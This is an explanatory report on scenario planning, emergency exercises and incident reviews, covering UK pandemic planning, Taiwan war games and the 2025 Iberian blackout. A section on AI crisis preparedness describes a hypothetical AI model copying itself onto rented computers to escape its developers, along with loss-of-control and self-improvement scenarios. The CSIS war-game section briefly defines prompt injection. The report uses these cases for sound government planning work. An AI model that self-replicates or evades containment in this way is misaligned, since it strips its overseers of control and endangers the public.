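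Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, defended its approach at the inquiry. She said that nobody could plan for everything, that the system aimed to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly, and that her staff did not have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a reasonable explanation across a register of dozens of risks, but less reasonable for the risk that officials ranked highest.

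Some criticism of the risk assessment predates Covid-19. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, urged officials in 2013 and 2014 to use it more for preventing risks, and his successor Patrick Vallance wrote in July 2019 that it did not properly capture how one risk can worsen another. SARS and MERS had shown that new coronaviruses could spread between people, and one of the inquiry's experts thought that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Still, the missing scenario is easier to identify in 2024 than it was in 2019. Experts throughout the Western world had regarded flu as the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is.

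Hallett recommended that the UK's governments rely less on reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios, covering different risks and different degrees of each. She also wanted planners to give likelihood less weight, since a rare event can still do enormous damage.

### What the government changed

The UK government kept using the reasonable worst-case scenario. In an update on its response to the inquiry, the government (2025) promised to review its method from late 2025 and to consider how to make variations and additional scenarios more prominent. It had already set up expert groups to challenge the assumptions behind each risk and begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to compare the country's capabilities with a broader range of scenarios.

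The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier pandemic scenario was based on flu and reports that planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread: through the air, blood and sex, touch, food and water, and insects and other carriers. The UK Health Security Agency has also published its first assessment of health risks, the *Health Security Risk Assessment*, which has a separate reasonable worst-case scenario for each hazard.

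The range of severity has changed less. The 2026 guide describes a pandemic caused by an unknown "disease X" and puts its likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent over five years. It says the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than 50 per cent but gives no other figure, so a hospital manager still cannot tell from the guide which preparations would also suit a milder pandemic. The classified assessment may give more detail.

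### Sizing the armed forces

Defence ministries use scenarios to decide how many soldiers, ships and aircraft to pay for. In the Bottom-Up Review of 1993, American officials imagined Iraq attacking Kuwait and Saudi Arabia at nearly the same time as North Korea attacked South Korea. They estimated that one such war would require four or five Army divisions and ten Air Force fighter wings. The review called for ten active divisions and twenty fighter wings, about twice as many. Without the assumption that two wars might coincide, the United States could have planned for a much smaller force.

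In the 2010s the Pentagon's policy office led the writing of these defence planning scenarios. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, worked out how commanders would fight each war, and a third office supplied data for analysts. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps then used the results to determine what forces they needed.

Michael Fitzsimmons argues in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019) that the Pentagon's scenarios often fail to inform strategy. The same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the scenarios and their supporting data were so detailed that officials struggled to keep them up to date. It also found that the military services rarely used the scenarios to examine forces very different from the ones they already planned to have.

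Pentagon analysts cannot estimate how many tanks a war would require without assuming where it would be fought, how long it would last and who would join in. But if each scenario takes many months to prepare, officials will write only a few, and those may be out of date when a defence secretary needs them. A military service that has justified its budget with one scenario also has little reason to welcome another in which it needs fewer ships.

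The UK's Ministry of Defence has used planning assumptions to set how many operations the forces should be able to carry out at once, and classified scenarios to work out what each operation would need. In its 1998 review, the ministry assumed the forces might fight one war on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War or run two smaller deployments. It did not expect both deployments to involve warfighting, or the two to overlap for more than six months. From 2006 to 2009, British troops fought in Iraq and Afghanistan at the same time. The ministry had planned for operations of that size, but not for fighting two at once for three years.

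### From scenarios to capabilities

Planners can also use scenarios to list what a government must be able to do, and then prepare to do those things whatever the cause of the emergency. In the mid-2000s the US Department of Homeland Security worked out which tasks responders would face in each of 15 National Planning Scenarios. It grouped those tasks into capabilities, such as treating large numbers of injured people, and published the result in 2007 as the Target Capabilities List.

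Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the 15 scenarios were skewed towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. Twelve were related to terrorism, and the other three were a flu pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

For example, if officials rank capabilities by the number of scenarios that call for them, a capability that helps only after terrorist attacks could score 12 out of 15. One that helps only after earthquakes and hurricanes would score two, even though hurricanes threaten the United States every year. The choice of scenarios would give terrorism six times as much weight without anyone deciding that it matters that much more.

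The skew matters less for capabilities that help in many kinds of emergency. A hospital that can treat hundreds of people after a bombing can also treat them after an earthquake. Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate how much less prepared the skew left the country for natural disasters. They also criticise the government for letting the same scenarios shape the list long after the threats had changed.

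### Applying the method to AI crises

In February 2026, a minister answered a parliamentary question about expanding the UK's risk register to include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 register described AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does its damage gradually. The 2026 guide discusses AI as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

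Mengesha and colleagues object that a register based on likelihood and a short time horizon tends to miss sudden AI crises, because nobody can estimate their likelihood well. They suggest asking what a government would have to do if one happened today. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, someone would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the company that owns the computers shut the model down.

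To avoid a set like the one dominated by terrorism, the researchers chose four classes of threat and varied three yes-or-no features within each. This gives eight combinations per class, so the design calls for 32 scenarios, but the researchers give totals of both 28 and 29 for the scenarios they used. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe one.

| Class of threat | Features that vary |
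|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Whether few or many have access to the AI; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority to use the AI in this way; whether a human approves the key action |
| AI and biology | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority; whether few or many have access |
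| AI and cyber attacks | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether few or many have access; whether a human approves the key action |

They described each capability as an action and its target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. For each scenario, they first asked whether it created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

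The scores depend on when the government acts, so the researchers divided each scenario into points in time. They looked for the earliest point when action was needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. In the example of the escaped model, an order to one cloud company might work on the first day but not after the model has copied itself to computers in ten countries.

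A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Suppose raters judge the power to order a shutdown necessary and highly effective against the escaped model, with moderate side effects because other customers would lose service. Suppose also that the scenario is a global catastrophe but does not threaten human survival. The table shows which of five rules this capability would satisfy.

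| Rule | What the rule requires | Does the shutdown power pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | At least partly effective, without severe side effects | Yes |
| Decisive only | Highly effective, without severe side effects | Yes |
| Do no harm | At least partly effective, costing only money and effort | No |
| No substitute | Necessary and at least partly effective | Yes |
| Worst case | As above, in a scenario that threatens human survival | No |

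The researchers repeated this for each capability and scenario, then ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they satisfied each rule. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. If that result holds up, a government could start preparing without first agreeing on how cautious to be.

The rule that counts only decisive actions gave a different result from the others. Under it, mobilising institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI models already in use passed in 32 per cent. Mobilising institutions scored low because coordination rarely ends a crisis, even though it helps in almost all of them. The agreement among the other rules is also less significant than it appears, because they all accept capabilities that are only partly effective, and a broad capability such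 as mobilising institutions will nearly always be at least that.

In the pilot, the gap between what the scenarios demanded and what officials could improvise in time was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyber attacks. Governments already have public health agencies and cyber security teams, but few have an office responsible for containing an AI model. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the capabilities at once, so a government that had built only half of them might still fail.

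These figures come from a very small trial. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. Containment could rank quite differently once someone rates the other 52. The researchers describe the numbers as illustrative and treat the ranking as tentative. A full assessment would take thousands of judgements, many of them about powers no government has ever used.

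The results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Giving each class eight scenarios treats cyber attacks and loss of control as equally important, and another team could have chosen different classes or features. Mengesha and colleagues accept this and argue for stating the choices openly so that others can dispute them. A government cannot use the method to decide how much to spend on each capability or when to start building it.

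Two of the recommendations cost little and do not depend much on the scores. A government could name the institution that would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether its officials already have working contacts at AI companies and among allied regulators. The UK already reviews its general emergency capabilities in this way. In 2026 it assessed all 23 and, for the first time, had a separate team challenge the findings.

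## How are scenarios used in training and exercises?

In an exercise, people work through a scenario as if it were happening to them. Organisers use exercises to give staff practice and to find out before a real emergency whether plans and equipment work.

### Turning a scenario into an exercise

The electricity operator could build an exercise from the Empty Yard scenario, in which the operator has one spare transformer left and the neighbour's agents attack two cities on the same night. The cheapest version is a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants decide how they would respond as a facilitator reveals the scenario.

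The organisers start with an objective that the participants could fail to meet. "Decide which city gets the spare, and name the person who can order it sent" is better than a vague objective such as "Improve readiness" because an observer can see whether the participants did it.

They then write the opening situation, which determines what the exercise can test. If it opens on the night of the attack, nobody has to decide whether to guard the substations. After the opening, the facilitator introduces injects, which are events or pieces of information that prompt a decision.

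| Time in the story | Inject | Decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | A transformer fails in the northern city, cause unknown | Send the spare now or wait? | If they send it, a lorry leaves at 22:00 |
| 23:00 | A second transformer fails in the southern city, where the hospital has generator fuel for 12 hours | Which city gets the spare? | A lorry already heading north loses an hour turning back |
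| 01:00 | Reporters ask about a rumour that the blackout will last a month | Who answers, and what do they say? | If nobody answers, drivers start queuing for petrol |
| 03:00 | Police close a bridge south of the depot | Wait, take another route or change cities? | A lorry that left for the south by midnight has already crossed |

The second inject contains a trap. Installing a large transformer takes days, so the spare cannot help the hospital before its fuel runs out. A good team will notice this and send fuel.

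Participants should know only what someone in their role would know. The control room might hear about the second failure before the press officer does, and nobody knows at first that the two failures are connected. In its 2026 simulation of a Taiwan crisis, George Mason University's Schar Strategic Gaming Project deliberately spread information among the players, so they had to find out what their colleagues knew.

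During an exercise, observers record who made each decision, when, and with what information, without helping the participants. In the debrief, participants explain their choices so the group can distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information. Every problem they find needs a named person to fix it and a date for checking the fix.

### Tabletop exercises, war games and rehearsals

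A tabletop exercise is good for finding confusion over who is in charge, but participants can say they would send a lorry without anyone checking that it starts. In a war game, another team plays the adversary and tries to win. In a full-scale rehearsal, people use the real equipment.

| Type | What the operator could test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Whether managers agree on who decides | Whether crews can do what managers promise |
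| War game | Whether an opponent can get round the plan | Whether the real opponent would choose the same moves |
| Full-scale rehearsal | How long it takes to load and move a transformer | Rare or dangerous conditions that nobody can safely recreate |

Taiwan used two of these types in the summer of 2026. More than 370 officials and officers worked through a Chinese blockade, an earthquake, hijacked television broadcasts, sabotage, a run on the banks and unrest, followed by an invasion, according to AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026). The whole chain is very unlikely, but it makes ministries compete for the same soldiers and engineers, which they would not have to do if they practised each emergency separately.

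In August, Taiwan's government slowed mobile data for 30 minutes in 14 cities and counties. Ho and Chen, in *Taiwan's First Mobile Network Slowdown Drill*, report that critics objected because other countries generally simulate such failures instead of disrupting a live service. A real slowdown can reveal that a payment system or an ambulance service depends on mobile data when its managers didn't know it did. But Yip (2026), in *Taiwan's internet blackout drill tests cyberattack readiness*, found little public urgency, and the drill left out the south and east, which matter for the armed forces and industry. Half an hour is also too short to show what people would do on the second day of a disruption.

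### When participants change the story

In a written scenario, the writer decides what every actor does, but participants in an exercise supply their own actions and reasons, and the facilitators have to keep the rest of the story consistent with them. If the operator's team persuades the health service to evacuate the southern hospital at midnight, a later inject about the hospital's generator no longer makes sense.

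Facilitators therefore need rules for what follows from each choice and should write them before the exercise. In the nineteenth century, some Prussian officers used tables and dice to settle the result of each move, while others left it to an experienced umpire. Participants can check whether a table is fair, but the table will not cover a move that nobody foresaw. An umpire can handle any move but may be reluctant to rule against a superior. The operator could use fixed rules for travel and repair times and an umpire for everything else.

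Taiwan's Office of the President describes one of its exercises as having "scenarios, but no scripts". Participating units did not prepare notes and had to propose countermeasures on the spot. Organisers often script their exercises because nobody wants to look foolish in front of the senior people watching.

The best-known example is Millennium Challenge, a 2002 exercise that cost the US military about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the US side could not intercept them, then attacked with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats and sank 16 warships. The organisers refloated the fleet and limited what Van Riper could do next, and he gave up his command in protest.

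The organisers had a reason to restart, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise later stages that required a fleet. Restarting is reasonable if the organisers record the defeat in their report and investigate its cause. But once the controllers had restricted what the enemy could do, an American victory could no longer show that the new methods worked against an opponent free to choose its own moves.

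### The 2026 exercises on a Taiwan crisis

On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played a war game about Chinese cyberattacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran it and called it a tabletop exercise, but it had an active opponent, an AI agent called Red Kraken that played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent had learned from Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

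Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a game whose players included the Republicans Michael McCaul, Eli Crane and Michael Guest and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. The game opens in the summer of 2027. China is holding a huge military exercise that cuts Taiwan off, and American officials cannot tell whether it is a threat, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Intelligence analysts suspect that Chinese hackers are attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether moving troops would deter China or make matters worse. Reporters had to leave before play began so that the lawmakers could speak freely.

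Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The five traditional targets were ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports, and roads. The other five were stolen credentials, misinformation, false sensor readings, logistics software, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent.

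There were three moves:

1. The Americans spread their tokens across old and new targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days.
2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers to the military.
3. The Americans still defended a broad range of targets. Red Kraken went after undefended AI software that forecasts demand and routes cargo, so that officials would make decisions using false information.

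CSIS concludes that China could delay an American deployment without doing permanent damage, and that each defensive choice showed the attacker where to go next. It recommends protecting both the ports and the commercial software that military transport relies on, and keeping manual procedures for when that software fails. It also wants Congress to fund more games against AI opponents and use them to test draft laws.

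Part of this result comes from the scoring rule. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of ten targets. An attacker who puts five on each of four targets wins all four. The defender wins none, because it leads by two on the other six and a lead of two is not enough to win. Any opponent who concentrates tokens this way beats an even defence, even without knowing Chinese doctrine. The rule is partly realistic, since real hackers look for weak points, but it builds in the attacker's advantage, so the game cannot demonstrate that advantage. CSIS also does not explain how it converted a lead in tokens into three to five days of disruption.

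CSIS also says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One game cannot establish that without a comparison, such as the moves experienced China analysts would have made in the same position. The agent's training material is also skewed towards operations that someone discovered. The advice to map the software that military transport depends on is sound even if Red Kraken is a poor imitation of Beijing, because a criminal gang or a faulty update could also stop that software.

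The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes McCaul's conclusion that Taiwan is poorly prepared, both militarily and against cyberattack. The game tested American networks, so it could not have shown this, though he may be right. Participants often leave an exercise more certain of what they already believed, which is a reason to write down their views beforehand.

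Other exercises involved different targets and led their organisers to different priorities. SETN's *中國駭客狂轟美5000水廠！台海若開戰 救人還是援台逼出兩難*, a Taiwanese report on a WIRED article, describes a closed-door exercise, also set in 2027, in which hackers disabled 5,000 American water utilities. Insurers then had to choose between helping hospitals and supporting the military effort for Taiwan. After an exercise reported in October, the organisers warned that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting a war, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*. They considered a military operation less likely and thought the United States was better prepared for one, according to Novinky's *USA nejsou připravené na čínské kyberútoky na Tchaj-wanu*.

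The organisers chose what to attack, so a budget official should not treat any of these games as evidence that ports matter more than water. A weakness that turns up in several different scenarios is more convincing. Harding and Dickson report in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that an earlier set of games about a deadly cyberattack showed that American policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict, which would be a problem whichever target was attacked first.

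### The UK's pandemic exercises

The UK practised for pandemics for years before Covid-19, and Hallett lists the main exercises from 2003 to 2018. One of the largest, Winter Willow, involved more than 5,000 people in 2007. Hallett concludes that the country was still ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, though in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought it was among the best prepared in the world.

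Two exercises in 2016 had already found serious gaps. In February, health officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS. They asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation and a briefing on South Korea's 2015 outbreak. Both subjects became important in the 2020 pandemic, but the government did not publish the exercise report until 2021, after a doctor had campaigned for its release.

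Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, tested the UK's response to a flu pandemic and had about 950 participants. Public Health England's report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons. Local officials doubted, for example, that social care could look after the patients hospitals planned to discharge to make room. In spring 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month.

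Exercise Cygnus opened in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, when the virus was already widespread. This was a sensible way to put hospitals and mortuaries under strain, but it meant nobody had to decide whether to close borders, trace contacts or order people to stay at home. The government's flu scenario also left out these decisions, so the exercise could not have corrected that omission.

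Ministers responded to Cygnus by setting up a board to improve readiness for pandemic flu. It produced some useful work, including a draft law that officials later used for the Coronavirus Act. But the board did not meet for a year from November 2018, because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 officials counted only eight of the 22 lessons as complete. Hancock argued at the inquiry that the no-deal work had also helped, because it made the health service better able to manage its medicine supplies.

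Brexit does not fully explain why the work was left unfinished, since it did not interrupt that work until two years after Cygnus. Audit Scotland, the country's public spending watchdog, reported in 2021 that the Scottish government had also not fully acted on the lessons of three exercises between 2015 and 2018, including lessons on protective equipment and social care. Exercise reports usually go to the people who took part, who may not control the budget for the recommended changes. If nobody is accountable for completing those changes, the same problems will recur in the next exercise.

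Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She wants governments to publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and a plan of action within six, unless national security prevents it. The government held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. Publication would let outsiders see which lessons still need action, but it would not guarantee that governments act on them.

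### Do exercises improve performance?

Most organisers ask participants whether they found the exercise useful, but the answers are a poor measure of what people learned. In 1997 George Alliger and colleagues combined the results of 34 studies of workplace training. How much trainees enjoyed a course had a correlation of 0.07 with how well they later used the training at work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.18, for how useful they said the training was.

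Studies of emergency exercises are often weak. A 2004 review by Edbert Hsu and colleagues of the evidence on training hospital staff for mass casualties included 21 studies. Seventeen covered drills, four covered technology such as computer simulations, and none covered tabletop exercises, the most affordable kind. The drills helped staff learn procedures and find problems, but most of the studies had serious design flaws.

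The evidence for debriefs is stronger. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people and compared those who had debriefs with those who did not. Debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. The effect size was 0.67, meaning a typical debriefed person did better than about three-quarters of the others. Many of these groups repeated a similar task soon afterwards, so the gain may be smaller when a rare emergency comes years later.

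The Vietnam War offers evidence that practice against a realistic opponent helps in real combat. Between 1965 and 1968, the US Navy and Air Force each shot down a little over two enemy aircraft for every one they lost in air combat. During a long pause in the fighting, the Navy opened its Topgun school, where pilots fought instructors who flew like the enemy and then reviewed each fight in detail. The Air Force made no comparable change. When air combat resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to 12.5 while the Air Force's stayed at about two, according to a 2001 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

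This was not a controlled experiment, as the two services flew different aircraft and missions. The Navy's ratio is also based on so few losses that one or two more would have cut it sharply. Still, the gap is large. Unlike participants in a yearly tabletop exercise, the pilots practised the same skill many times against an opponent who was trying to beat them, and they soon learned what they had done wrong.

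*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber security, recommends scoring people on comparable exercises over time. In its invented example, an analyst completes a task with 50 per cent accuracy in four hours, and 24 days later completes a similar one with 75 per cent accuracy in three. Such scores are better than a satisfaction survey, but the analyst may have become used to the test. To check whether the training helped, an agency could train half its teams, then give every team the same unfamiliar incident before training the rest.

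### False lessons and false confidence

An exercise can also make people worse at responding. If the operator's organisers always leave the telephones working, staff will learn to rely on them, and that habit may stay with them longer than anything in the debrief. An attack that always begins at nine in the morning, with every manager in the room, will hide the fact that only one person knows how to authorise the lorry.

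Success is easy to misread too. If the operator's team sends the spare to the right city within the hour, the board may conclude that the company can handle an attack, when the team has only shown that it can choose which of two cities should get a single spare in good condition. The report should list what the organisers assumed or left out next to the result, so that the board can judge how much the success shows.

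The operator should also change the scenario each time. After several winters of Empty Yard, its managers will choose quickly between two cities, and some will know which injects are coming. The next exercise could open with a fire at the depot that destroys the last spare.

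## How are scenarios used to review an incident?

After an incident, investigators know the outcome and have to work out what led to it. They check competing accounts against the evidence, ask what would have happened if one thing had been different, and compare the incident with the scenarios planners already had.

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Trains stopped, and phone networks and cash machines failed. By the next morning, the grid operators had restored more than 99 per cent of the supply, but nobody could yet explain the blackout.

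### Testing the rival explanations

Within two days, politicians, engineers and journalists had suggested a cyberattack, a rare atmospheric phenomenon, swings in the grid's frequency, too much solar power and too little inertia, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025). Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency. Euronews (2025) reported that news agencies had attributed the atmospheric theory to the Portuguese grid operator, REN, which denied proposing it.

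The cyberattack theory had a precedent in Ukraine, where hackers had cut off electricity, as Spain's National Court, the Audiencia Nacional (2025), noted in its order opening an investigation. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, announced the day after the blackout that it had found no intrusion. According to Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack as the cause* (2025), Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez kept the possibility open because the government wanted its own analysis, covering power stations as well as the transmission grid. This was sensible because the operator was checking its own systems, and an attacker could have entered through someone else's.

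The government's committee had one group examine the digital systems and another the electrical ones. More than 75 people in six teams looked for signs of an attack at the grid operator, the companies' control centres and the power stations. La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025) reports that they found security weaknesses but no evidence of an attack at any of the three. In January 2026 the judge closed the case because there were not even minimal signs of sabotage, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026).

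The electrical measurements explain the collapse without an attacker, which is a better reason to reject the cyberattack theory than the lack of any trace of an attack. A skilled attacker might leave no trace, and the search had gaps. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) acknowledges that companies supplied their data voluntarily, that some measuring equipment had the wrong settings, and that some information never arrived.

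ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, also set up a panel of 49 experts. The table compares the other theories with what investigators and reporters found. The inertia result comes from the panel's final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

| Theory | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Atmospheric phenomenon | The weather was fair |
| Too little inertia | Spain would have fallen out of step with the European grid even with much more inertia |
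| Too much solar power | Solar farms could have helped to control the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to |
| Swings in frequency | The swings were real, and the steps that operators took to calm them raised the voltage |

The last two theories were therefore partly right. Both pointed to something that contributed to the blackout, but neither explained it alone.

### Thirty-three seconds

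Voltage tends to rise when power lines carry little electricity, which often happens on sunny days because solar panels supply nearby homes and businesses. Operators lower it with equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. If the voltage climbs too high, generators disconnect to prevent damage.

This timeline combines La Moncloa's account with ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

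| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 April, 20:00 | One of ten power stations booked to control voltage reports that it will be unavailable, and Red Eléctrica does not replace it for the middle of the next day |
| 28 April, 10:30 | The voltage begins to vary noticeably but stays within the legal limits |
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Power swings across the grid, and operators calm it |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
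| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids are dead |

The generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Without them the voltage rose further, which made more generators disconnect. Automatic defences then cut off customers. This helps when a grid is short of power, but it could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage.

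Europe's official incident scale barely captured the problem. High voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to a passage from the panel's report reproduced on the legal blog gruizlegal (2026). In Spain it lasted 16 seconds. The earlier swings did not break any of the scale's criteria either. An analyst who looked only for recorded violations would have missed the main cause of the blackout.

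### Changing one thing

A timeline lists the events before the collapse but doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, investigators can change one event in a simulation and run the simulation again.

Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) presents two such tests. In the first, the power stations that had to control voltage follow the rules, so Spain loses only the generators that disconnected incorrectly, and the grid survives. In the second, a direct-current link to France runs in a different mode, but more than 12,000 megawatts still disconnect within five seconds and the grid collapses.

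Both results suit Red Eléctrica, because the first implies that the power stations were at fault and the second implies that the operator's choice of how to run the link was not. They may be correct, since ENTSO-E's panel also found that conventional power stations had not controlled the voltage effectively. But neither simulation tests what would have happened if Red Eléctrica had replaced the missing power station.

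The Spanish committee left that possibility open. It concluded that the operator had booked too little voltage control, or that the power stations had delivered less than they should have, or both. Red Eléctrica (2026) maintained that the panel's final report showed no cause attributable to the company. The panel did not assign liability.

More simulations might not settle the dispute. Suppose the grid would have survived if the operator had booked another power station, and would also have survived if the existing ones had followed the rules. Both failures were then necessary for the blackout, and who should have acted depends on the parties' duties, which can't be determined by simulation. A fair review should at least simulate changes to every party's actions, including those of the party paying for the review.

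### Looking behind the last error

A simple chain of events runs from high voltage to the first disconnection to the collapse. A reviewer who stops at the last error would tell the owners to change the settings on the generators that disconnected too early. That would help, but it would leave the grid almost as short of voltage control as before.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to look further back. She treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. Investigators first describe the loss and the limits that should have prevented it. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. They ask what each person or organisation in it was responsible for, what they knew, and why their actions seemed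 reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure to cut costs.

In the Spanish case, the control structure would include the regulator that approves the rules, the grid operator that books power stations, and the companies that run them. The panel's findings can fill in much of it:

- Many wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage changed.
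- Conventional power stations had to meet their voltage-control target at least 75 per cent of the time, but they lost no money if they missed it.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected.
- Staff switched the shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected.

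The regulation specialist Lo Schiavo (2026) points out that the voltage rules dated from 2000, before Spain had many renewable generators. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had already noticed the gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. A chain of events that begins on the morning of the blackout would leave out this delay.

CAST can produce a long list of conditions without showing which to fix first. Most of the evidence for it comes from case studies in which analysts using it found more contributing factors than the original investigation had. This is weak evidence, because an analyst can always find more factors, and some of them will not have mattered.

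### Comparing the event with the planners' scenarios

Investigators can also check whether planners had expected anything similar. The Spanish and Portuguese defence plans relied on the assumption that cutting off customers would save the grid, which proved false in a blackout caused by high voltage. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe and recommends that defence plans take account of rapid changes in voltage.

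The UK already had a scenario for a national power outage before the blackout in Spain and Portugal. According to the government's guide to its 2026 risk register, the new edition incorporates lessons from the "cascading voltage surge" there. Officials kept the scenario's rating at low likelihood and catastrophic impact. The guide's summary of changes does not specify which assumptions they revised, so readers cannot tell from it how much the blackout altered the scenario.

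Other incidents led to new entries. Officials drew on the global IT outage of July 2024 for the scenario of a widespread digital failure, and on reported attacks against water companies for the scenario of a cyberattack on water infrastructure.

Keeping the rating for a power outage seems reasonable, since one blackout on a grid with different rules is weak evidence of the odds in Britain. The British grid operator judged the country well protected against the same sequence of events, according to Spencer Jones (2025) in *UK grid is resilient to Iberia-style blackout says NESO report*. UKERC warns against complacency, noting that a British failure in August 2019, which cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, had already shown the need to check whether power stations deliver the services they sell.

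### How could it have been worse?

After a disaster, people usually ask how someone could have prevented it. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, recommends also asking how it could have been worse. Psychologists call an imagined worse outcome a downward counterfactual. Woo and his colleagues set out the method in *Reimagining History*, published by the insurance market Lloyd's in 2017.

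The analyst starts with a real event, which may have done little harm, and changes one detail at a time to make the outcome worse. Each change must be possible, and the analyst also judges how likely it was. The resulting scenario differs from the real event in only a few known ways.

Near misses matter because a short record of disasters depends heavily on luck. Suppose a grid has had ten near misses in twenty years, each with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a national blackout. The chance that none did is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A planner who counts only blackouts would then see none in twenty years, even though the near misses gave reason to expect about one. The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, so the estimate based on near misses is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of the grid.

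The crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 shows how the method applies to security. On 31 October 1999 the aircraft left New York for Cairo and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. American investigators attributed the crash to the co-pilot's actions, though Egypt disputed this. An analyst could have imagined the aircraft diving into a city instead of the ocean, then a hijacker at the controls, then more aircraft. On 11 September 2001, hijackers using four aircraft killed 2,977 people. An al-Qaeda newspaper later claimed that Osama bin Laden, on hearing of the EgyptAir crash, had asked why the pilot did not fly into a building.

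Spain also had near misses to work from. In July 2021 a fault separated the Iberian Peninsula from the European grid for about an hour, and some customers lost power. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (ACER, the EU's energy regulators' agency, 2022) stressed the need to stop generators on local networks from disconnecting. On 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout, Spanish distribution networks recorded excessive voltage. A planner could have asked what would happen if the voltage rose like that again with one fewer power station controlling it.

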